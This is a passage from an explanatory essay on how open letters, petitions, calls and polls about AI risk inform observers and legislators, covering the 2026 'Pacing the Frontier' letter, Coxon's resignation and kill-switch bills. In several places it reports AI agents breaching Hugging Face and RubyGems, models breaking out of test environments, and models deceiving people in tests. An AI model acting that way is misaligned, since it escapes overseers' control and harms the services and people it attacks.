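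Rival letters reduce the value of a list in a different way. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its release. That October, more than 70 people, including LeCun, signed a statement arguing that openness makes AI safer, organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

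Hundreds of thousands of people work in computing, so an organiser can find a thousand of them to support almost any respectable opinion. A thousand names would be about equally likely whether or not AI was dangerous, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Comparing the lists by length would therefore be weak evidence, even though it would favour the conclusion that AI is safe. To learn more, an observer would have to know how many people refused to sign, or how the signers compare with others in their field.

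Rival letters and statements also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. One person could consistently sign both the extinction statement and a letter praising AI's benefits, because a technology can do a great deal of good and still carry a small risk of catastrophe.

The conflict was more practical in July 2026. Shortly before Pacing the Frontier, another group published an open letter in favour of open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Willison, its writers placed such models in a long tradition of learning from existing technology and improving it. Anthropic did not sign. In its reply three days later, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the US, and that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he denied ever having sought a ban on open weights. Governments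 would find it hard to slow the use of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so anyone who supported both letters would eventually have to choose between them.

### What the employees asked for

Pacing the Frontier is the best example of a late letter that told observers something new. Its signers write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then build better AI systems, and progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers say society might then need more time, but no company or country can slow down alone without falling behind, and nobody has the technical or political means to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

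Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the signatories wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thought the request should ideally be uncontroversial, since governments that wait until they need a way to slow AI down may have to use a much worse one.

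The signers were more senior than one might expect of people criticizing their own industry. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The campaign's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signers and 76 personal comments.

### Why insiders were informative

Employees can see things that outsiders can't, including models their companies haven't released and how much research those models already do. A professor can argue that automated AI research would be dangerous, but an engineer at OpenAI is in a better position to know whether it is near. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote on the website that even for him the recent pace had been "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, has worked in AI for a decade and wrote that in recent years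 progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. In these comments, experienced people describe what they noticed at work, which is closer to the scattered private information in Lohmann's and Battaglini's models than most petition comments are.

The signatures were also more credible because AI company employees often own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could make those shares worth less. An observer would expect them to play down the danger, so a warning from them is harder to explain away than one from a campaign group. The campaign also drew on a known population, so Andrew Trask could estimate what share of each company's staff had signed, which nobody can do for an open petition.

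The risk of signing depended on the employer. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and staff run very little risk by signing something their chief executive has signed. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Employees there couldn't know how their managers would react, so signing was probably riskier for them. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, which makes a signature from its staff less surprising. For both reasons, a signature from a Google or Meta employee should change an observer's mind more than one from an Anthropic employee.

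A copy of the list saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), contains 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, or about 24%. Signing anonymously is less risky, because neither a manager nor a future employer can hold it against the signer. But that so many people hid their names suggests they thought signing openly might harm them, which makes the named signatures more convincing.

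Employees of different companies may also form less correlated judgments than campaigners do, because they work on different models and see different internal results. But their companies compete for the same researchers, and the employees read the same papers and had all just heard about the breach at OpenAI, so the 1,134 signatures were still much weaker evidence than 1,134 independent opinions would have been.

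### A message from the companies to each other

Some of the intended readers worked at rival companies. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Before the statement, a researcher at Google might have been worried and suspected that people at OpenAI were worried too, but she couldn't be sure they knew she was worried.

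How much this helps depends on what each company would do if the others slowed down. If each would gladly slow down too, they mainly need to be sure of each other, and a public list of names can help a lot. If each would try to get ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios made, and knowing that everyone is worried does not solve the problem. They would need a way to check what their rivals are doing and to penalise cheating. The signers asked for technical and governance tools, so they apparently believed that goodwill would not be enough. Schulman wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

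Opponents of the letter argued for letting AI develop fast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi replied that the two sides disagree less about speed than it seems. He wrote that most signers want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents expect it to, and fear only the far faster progress that could follow once AI automates its own development. He more readily accepted the concern that any mechanism for pacing AI gives some group power over everyone's future. He saw that as a reason to design the mechanism well, but opponents could fairly answer that the letter doesn't specify who would control it.

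### The suspicion that the call served the companies

Critics had questioned signers' motives since the first letters. *Measuring the Machine* reports that detractors in 2023 accused prominent signers of trying to "moat out" their competitors, meaning to protect their own businesses from competition. The researcher Bryson called the extinction statement open interference in regulation. Others noted that some signers ran AI companies and could have paused their own work.

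Critics repeated the accusation in September 2026, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Most of the published criticism is about that essay rather than the employees' July letter, but the two have almost the same name and Amodei supported both.

David Karpf, who also defended MoveOn's email petitions, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not want the industry to regulate itself.

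Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. Companies that agree to slow down together may break it, so they have asked for an exemption. The same exemption might let them keep out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), compares the danger to what happened with American airlines, which gained so much influence over their regulator that it approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The July letter does not request an exemption, though a system for pacing all frontier companies could well require one.

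A signature is weaker evidence of danger when self-interest would make the signer likely to sign even if there were none. If Anthropic would gain from a slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous, its chief executive's call for one has a likelihood ratio near 1, however sincere he is. This argument is much weaker for ordinary employees, who have little say over strategy, and weaker still for those at companies that were behind.

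The accusation can also be made whether a company is behind or ahead. In 2023 critics said that Musk wanted a pause because his new company was behind, and in 2026 they said that Amodei wanted one because his was ahead. Both could be right, since a halt that applies only to the strongest models lets others catch up, whereas an industry-wide limit on speed tends to keep the current ranking. But if critics would suspect a company's motives whatever its position, their suspicion doesn't help anyone judge whether the warning is true. The accusation works better as an argument about who should control a pause or slowdown, which is how Karpf used it.

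Ekmekci and Lauermann observe that politicians often try to weaken protests by claiming that the protesters are paid or have hidden aims. In their model, this works because it makes turnout seem less informative. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

### Reactions in China

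Chinese officials suspected the opposite, that a slowdown would benefit only America. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry's spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

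They had some reason for this. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China eventually while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts went further, arguing that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China.

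The employees' letter gave less cause for suspicion, because its signers called for an international effort and did not mention China or chips. But they addressed only the US government, and one Anthropic employee commented that a US-supported effort was essential for "the liberties of the free world", which a reader in Beijing could easily take as confirming the suspicion.

Suspicion is probably not the only reason the American calls had little effect in China. Lee argues that the Chinese debate about AI is mostly about political control versus speed, while the American one is about safety versus speed. In a September essay, China's minister of state security listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership and closer supervision of data, not slower development. Some Chinese researchers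 do worry about losing control of AI, but by Lee's account they have much less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

The objections continued into December. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back.

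If an observer in Beijing expects American companies to call for a slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous, their call gives him no reason to change his mind about the danger. More American signatures won't help much, because they all come from the side he distrusts. He would learn more from an act that set that side back, such as Anthropic giving up part of its lead. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, one of its researchers, that September was a sacrifice for him but not for the company. The observer might also take a warning from Chinese engineers more seriously, since they would have no reason to want China to fall behind.

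## How legislators respond to petitions, form messages and calls

A member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents and at most 18 permanent full-time staff, so junior aides and interns open nearly everything constituents send. The member usually sees only a summary.

### From the inbox to the weekly report

Staff first check where a message comes from. The contact forms on members' websites ask for a home address, and staff normally set aside messages from outside the district because the senders can't vote for or against the member. A petition fails this check if its signers gave only a name and an email address. This is a good reason for Team Human to ask for postal codes.

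Legislators' staff record each sender's name, subject and position in a database. Software groups messages with the same wording, so 500 copies of a form email may take little more work than one. A junior aide drafts a single reply for the whole group, a senior aide approves it, and the software fills in the names. An unusual letter takes longer because someone has to read it and write an answer. Interns often answer the phone and note who called and what they wanted.

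Many offices turn these records into a regular report. The member might learn that 140 people wrote in favour of a bill and 30 against, and read a few letters that staff thought worth passing on. Some members read far more of their mail than others.

The nonprofit 5 Calls writes phone scripts with legislative staff's call tallies in mind. Its script *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* begins with the caller's name, city and postal code, and includes an instruction to leave a full street address on voicemail so that staff count the call. Callers then choose up to three of six requests, including a ban on superintelligence, hearings, and oversight of data centres' use of land and water. A hurried intern may well omit the specific request and record only "regulate AI".

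Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, a form letter that people can sign by text message, contains almost the same six requests. Both texts misspell "rein in" as "reign in", so an aide who had seen one would recognise the other. On 5 October 2026, when the letter was five days old, it had 686 signers, an average of fewer than two per House district. Supporters can pay $500 to promote it by text to an estimated 8,420 people.

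Offices group messages because they get so many. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, estimated that Congress received 200 million letters and emails in 2004, four times as many as in 1995. That is more than 1,000 a day for each member. Half of the staff it surveyed at the time believed that organisers sent identical messages without the named constituents' knowledge.

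### How staff rank letters, calls and visits

In 2010 the foundation surveyed about 260 congressional staff on how much different kinds of contact would influence a member who had not made a firm decision.

| Contact from constituents | "Some" or "a lot" of influence | "A lot" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | 97% | 46% |
| Individually written postal letter | 90% | 20% |
| Individually written email | 88% | 19% |
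| Phone call | 86% | 14% |
| Form email | 51% | 1% |

An online petition most resembles the form email. Half of the staff thought even form emails had some influence, which suggests that offices don't simply throw them away. But the staff rated kinds of contact, not quantities, so their answers don't show how many form emails it takes to match one visit. They also had an obvious reason to tell a surveyor that they listen to constituents.

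In a later survey by the foundation, most staff said that 30 or fewer similar comments on a member's social media post would get the office's attention. But getting attention is much easier than changing a vote, and the 2010 question applied only to undecided members. That limit may matter less for AI, because many members had no settled view of superintelligence.

Visits rank highest, but not everyone gets to meet someone senior. In 2013, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access, working with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described the visitors as donors rather than only as constituents.

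Even a careful tally can mislead staff about what the district wants, because people who write in, like people who sign petitions, are self-selected. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and compared the aides' guesses about constituents' opinions with estimates from polls. The aides were often badly wrong, especially those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information about policy. Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, perhaps partly because Republicans had been contacting legislators more often.

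### Experiments on legislators' votes

Staff surveys show what aides believe about influence. To find out whether messages change votes, researchers have randomly chosen which legislators receive them.

Daniel Bergan ran an experiment in New Hampshire with groups that wanted a smoke-free workplace law. Their supporters emailed a random selection of state legislators, who voted for the measure at a rate roughly 20 percentage points higher than the others, according to *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment with phone calls in Michigan, where the legislature was considering a bill against bullying in schools. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) estimated that calls from constituents made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

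Those are very large effects for a few emails or calls, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones in Washington. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, who each represent about 3,400 people, earn $100 a year and have no personal staff. An email there goes to the legislator's own inbox, where it may be one of only a few on the subject. The president and the richest companies in the country have also taken sides on AI, which they had not done on smoking at work or bullying in schools.

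A legislature is also a small sample. Michigan's has 148 members. Suppose researchers arrange calls to half of them, and half of all members would vote yes with or without a call. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 12 points or more between the two groups, in either direction, about one time in seven. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing legislators of the same party with similar records, but they can't recruit more legislators. Members also talk to each other, so a call to one may influence another in the control group, which would make the calls look less effective than they were.

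*The Limits of Lobbying*, a later paper by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments that they ran with interest groups in two state legislatures. None had a detectable effect on legislators. These results don't directly contradict Bergan's, because pressure from an organised group differs from messages from a legislator's own voters, but they are a reason not to rely on two encouraging studies.

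Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tried giving legislators better information instead of more pressure. In 2008 they polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's 70 House members the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Unlike petitions, polls also count people who disagree. An AI campaign choosing between advertising and polling might therefore do well to commission district polls, at least where it expects favourable results.

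### Letters written by machines

In the staff ranking, individually written emails come far above form emails, presumably because someone who writes their own email cares more than someone who clicks to send a form one. That inference is weaker now that people can use language models to produce individual emails with little effort.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators could tell letters written by students from letters written by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. They emailed about 32,000 letters to about 7,100 legislators on six subjects, including gun control, health and taxes. Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the GPT-3 letters.

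A reply is a limited measure of influence, since an office can answer a letter without counting it or changing a vote because of it. But if offices were good at spotting machine-written letters, the gap in reply rates should have been much larger. Anyone can now produce 1,000 letters for very little money, each with its own anecdote and spelling mistakes.

This kind of fraud predates language models. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that about 18 million of the 22 million public comments on the 2017 repeal of US internet regulations were fake, and that the campaigns behind some of the fake comments had also sent Congress half a million letters.

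If an organiser had a model rewrite each supporter's form email so that no two were alike, the first office to receive them would probably take them more seriously than identical ones. Once staff expect this, though, they have less reason to treat any well-written letter as a sign of effort, including those that constituents wrote themselves. Address checks help detect invented people but not real constituents who let a model do the writing. Calls can be faked too, now that software can imitate voices. Visits, which already ranked highest, are therefore likely to carry even more weight.

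### Britain's official petition system

Congress has no official online petition system. The White House promised to answer any petition on its We the People site that gathered 100,000 signatures in 30 days, but the site closed in January 2021.

The UK Parliament runs a petitions website. A British citizen or UK resident can start a petition there with the support of five other people, and has six months to collect signatures. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, a committee of MPs considers the petition for a debate and usually grants one. Signers confirm their email address and give a postcode, and the site publishes a map of signatures by constituency, so MPs can see how many of their own constituents signed. If signers were spread evenly over the 650 constituencies, 100,000 signatures would be about 154 in each.

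Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute followed petitions on an earlier version of the site and found that fewer than one in 100 reached 10,000 signatures and about one in 1,000 reached 100,000. Most successful petitions grew very fast at the start.

MPs hold most debates on petitions in a side room of Parliament, and can't use them to change the law. In 2019 more than six million people signed a petition to cancel Britain's departure from the European Union. The government refused, MPs debated the petition, and Britain left the following January. A 2015 petition for more research on brain tumours achieved much more with about 120,000 signatures. The Petitions Committee held an inquiry, and the government set up a working group, then committed £40 million to the research in 2018. By then Tessa Jowell, a former cabinet minister with a brain tumour, had also campaigned for the money,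 so the petition wasn't the only reason for the funding.

No petition on Parliament's site about the risk of extinction from AI appears to have reached 100,000 signatures. One from 2023 asked the government to seek a global moratorium on AI because of that risk, and closed with far fewer than 10,000. The large AI campaigns have mostly collected signatures on their own websites, where they can keep the email addresses and accept signers from any country, but no government has promised to respond to those petitions.

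### About 308 signers per district

If all 134,015 signers of the Statement on Superintelligence were American and spread evenly across the country, each House member would represent about 308 of them, or one in every 2,500 constituents. The true figure must be lower, because people outside the United States signed too. If half the signers were American, each member would represent about 154.

In 2024 Adam Gray won a House seat in California by 187 votes, so 308 people who voted on AI alone could have decided that election. But very few seats are that close, and most signers presumably care about other things too.

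Phone calls from the same 308 people would be much harder to overlook. At three minutes each, the calls would take an intern more than 15 hours to answer.

### ControlAI's messages and briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, asks people to write to their representatives instead of only signing, and its website has a tool for finding and contacting them. According to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group had helped "tens of thousands" of people do this by August 2026. If 30,000 of them were British, that would be about 46 for each MP.

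ControlAI also briefs lawmakers in person. It had met more than 400 in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and listed over 125 supporters among UK lawmakers and over 30 in Canada. Curated lists like these are more useful to a campaign than lists of the same length from almost any other profession, because the signers can vote on laws.

The group credits the British support partly to the thousands of messages that lawmakers received, which may be true of some MPs. But two of the four supporters named on the home page, Viscount Camrose and Lord Clement-Jones, sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents. Their support is better explained by briefings or by their own long involvement with technology policy, since Camrose had been the minister for AI.

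Briefings and messages probably make each other more effective. An MP who has received 40 letters about superintelligence has a reason to accept a meeting, and an MP who has just been to a meeting will understand the letters. ControlAI could test whether letters make MPs more likely to accept a briefing by choosing at random which MPs its supporters write to before it offers one, then comparing how many accept. It has not published such a test.

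The lawmakers also support something milder than ControlAI's own aim of banning superintelligence. *The Guardian* described their campaign in December 2025 as a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. An MP can back binding rules for these systems without wanting a ban, so ControlAI can't count every supporter as a vote for one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon got more reaction from Congress in three days than any AI petition had. On Tuesday the 8th, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

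Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Coxon said this meant he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he warned about what the pressure to race would make companies do.

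Several Anthropic employees who kept their jobs publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10%, according to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026).

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by Friday. Most were Democrats, but they included the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Sam Liccardo circulated what was in effect an open letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to recall the House at once and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. The letter had two other signatories when Solender (2026) reported on it in *Scoop*.

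Others were unmoved. A senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Johnson told CNN Congress should "not smother American innovation" and that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Republicans in Congress dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

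### The bills before and after the warning

Members quickly promoted several bills, but most of them already existed.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Public before Coxon's post? | What it would do | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Yes, since September 2025 | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asking for a vote |
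| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Yes, since 23 July | Make developers able to slow or shut down the most powerful systems | No vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Yes | Create national rules for developing and deploying new models | No vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | No | Require a shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | No | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Just unveiled |

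Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) nearly seven weeks before Coxon resigned. Besides requiring a kill switch, the bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The sponsors cited the breach by OpenAI's agents when they announced the bill, but the bill didn't originate with the breach either. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before the hacked company, Hugging Face, disclosed the intrusion. By 6 August Lieu was using the hacks to argue for passing the bill that year, in an interview republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

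On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single objection stops it. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. His objection doesn't show how many senators supported or opposed the bill. Senators can use such requests, as others use petitions, to show support for a cause with little effort.

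Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most ambitious bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

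The bill covers more than most people mean by superintelligence. Its definition includes any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it outperforms people at everything else. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so the ban, read strictly, could cover systems that companies sell today.

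Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition that could later be lifted, so their signatures support part of the Sanders bill but not a permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The sponsors did use signatures, releasing the bill with a statement of support from experts and current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. A short list of insiders can help a legislator answer critics who say a proposal was written without understanding the technology, even if none of the signers lives in the legislator's state.

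### How much the sacrifice explains

Coxon's resignation is the best available evidence that a public act of personal sacrifice can influence AI politics. Legislators reacted within a day, before Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down that Saturday and before Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, so the first calls for action can't have been a response to the chief executives. The legislators quoted in Solender's reports cited the insiders or the rogue agents, not the hundreds of thousands of names on petitions.

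It is much less clear that giving up the shares made the difference. The story of the shares came out a day after the posts, which had already spread widely by then. Hubinger and another colleague, Samuel Marks, kept their jobs and still got Congress's attention. Earlier sacrifices also had much less effect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth (OpenAI later let him keep them). There was no similar demand for emergency action from dozens of members of Congress that week.

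Circumstances had changed by 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that summer that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of test environments, so Coxon was warning about something members had recently read about in the news. More disclosures followed within days. Wimbish and Dayen list reports that Anthropic had halted research that could have led to biological weapons, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before attacking Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal cited attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill. Members also had a reason to be seen doing something because an election was less than two months away.

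A sacrifice is mainly evidence of sincerity. Coxon's sacrifice makes it hard to believe that his warning was marketing for Anthropic, but he could be sincere and still be mistaken about extinction. The anonymous Democrat who thought he was wrong didn't accuse him of lying.

Most members of Congress doubted that anything would pass soon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties canvassed by the Associated Press expected no movement. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The July breach and Coxon's posts alarmed legislators enough to produce statements and bills, but not votes.

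The bills gave later petitioners a specific request to make. In the week after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, a Resistbot form letter asked members to support both the superintelligence ban and the AI Kill Switch Act. An aide can record a constituent's position on a numbered bill far more easily than a general wish for safer AI.

Many House Democrats said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to set up the select committee that Lieu and Gallego wanted.

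## Measuring what an AI risk campaign changed

A signature count measures how many people came across a text and agreed to sign it. A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which a signature count can't measure. If a law would have passed anyway, a petition for it had no effect on the law, even with a million signatures.

In late 2025 the American campaign group Demand Progress led more than 250 organisations against a ban on state AI laws, which some members of Congress wanted to add to a defence spending bill. It reported more than 61,000 "petition actions", but one supporter can take several actions, so the number of people may be fewer than 61,000. Congress left the ban out of the bill, but governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to it, so it is unclear whether the petitions changed the outcome.

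| Outcome | What researchers could count | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Articles on AI risk before and after a launch | New models and accidents that were news anyway |
| Public opinion | Answers to the same question in repeated polls | Layoffs, electricity bills, people's own use of AI |
| Signers' later acts | Calls, donations, attendance | Signers cared more to begin with |
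| Lawmakers' words | Speeches, hearings, citations of a letter | Private briefings, an approaching election |
| Laws | Bills passed, and what they contain | Drafts older than the campaign, other lobbies |
| Company conduct | Delayed training runs, outside evaluators admitted | Competition, costs, a company's own accidents |

An organiser can run an experiment to measure how a petition affects signers' later actions, because a mailing list holds thousands of people and some can be left uninvited for comparison. Laws, speeches and company decisions have no such comparison group, so researchers mostly have to infer a campaign's effect from timing and from documents that mention it.

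### Polls on the extinction sentence

Researchers and pollsters have put the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement to people who were never asked to sign it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, starting three days after the statement's release. It recruited them on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and adjusted the results to match the population. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, commissioned a YouGov survey that July and reported it in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at their own university for *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. UK government researchers asked about nearly the same sentence in several countries.

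| Survey | Sample | Agreed with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% (26% disagreed) |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues, April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| UK government | Several countries | 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea |

Opinion probably didn't rise 11 points in the six weeks between the two American polls. One pollster sampled adults and the other voters, and they recruited people differently. The low figure at Harvard may partly reflect age, since Rethink Priorities estimated that Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. Ignorance of the subject is an unlikely explanation, because computer science students were over-represented in the sample and students who had taken a class on AI agreed more often than the rest.

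None of these figures measures what the statement changed, because nobody polled people on its wording before it was published. Rethink Priorities came closest to a before-and-after comparison. It asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, first in mid-April 2023 and again in early June, after the extinction statement came out. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. By its estimate, a randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no change. If the statement affected daily worry, the effect was tiny. The pause letter had already been out for three weeks by the April survey, so the comparison can't measure that letter's effect.

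### Agreeing with a sentence and caring about it

Someone who has never thought about human extinction can read the sentence, find it reasonable and agree within seconds. Respondents also don't have to choose between causes, because they can call any number of things a global priority. A question that makes people choose between issues, or name one unprompted, comes much closer to measuring what a politician needs to know.

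About 40% of the students in the Harvard survey agreed with the sentence. Hirabayashi and colleagues also asked an open question about students' biggest concerns. Of the 134 answers, 44 were about lost jobs and 9 were about extinction.

National surveys from 2023 show the same gap between agreement and concern. Most Americans agreed with the sentence, but Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% worried about AI "only a little bit" at most. When pollsters asked people that spring to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the polls, found fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. Even the AI Policy Institute acknowledged in its press release that AI was less salient than other topics.

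Some respondents ranked AI against other threats even though the question didn't ask them to. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that in 23.4% of the explanations, respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while in many others they argued that different threats were more imminent.

Shallow agreement still has some political value. A legislator who knows that most voters agree with the statement can act on it without expecting much backlash, even if few of them would reward her for it.

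Small changes in the wording of poll questions make it hard to track opinion over time. The AI Policy Institute reported in July 2023 that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A YouGov poll in March 2025 found 37% of adults concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In September 2026 the figure was 63%, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The numbers probably differ because many people think a disaster is possible without being concerned about it, rather than because fear halved and then recovered. To measure a campaign's effect on opinion, a pollster has to ask exactly the same question of the same kind of sample each time.

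### Polls on a prohibition or a pause

The Future of Life Institute released a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), alongside its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In the poll, 64% of 2,000 US adults wanted companies either to hold off building superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or never to build it. The interviews ended on 5 October, more than two weeks before the statement's launch, so the poll can't measure the statement's effect, but it would be a useful baseline if someone repeated it.

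Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, shows that the 64% includes 30% who said "never", which leaves about 34% for the conditional prohibition that the statement's signers asked for. Adding the two groups together is fair, since people who say "never" would presumably prefer a conditional ban to none, but the total combines support for two different policies.

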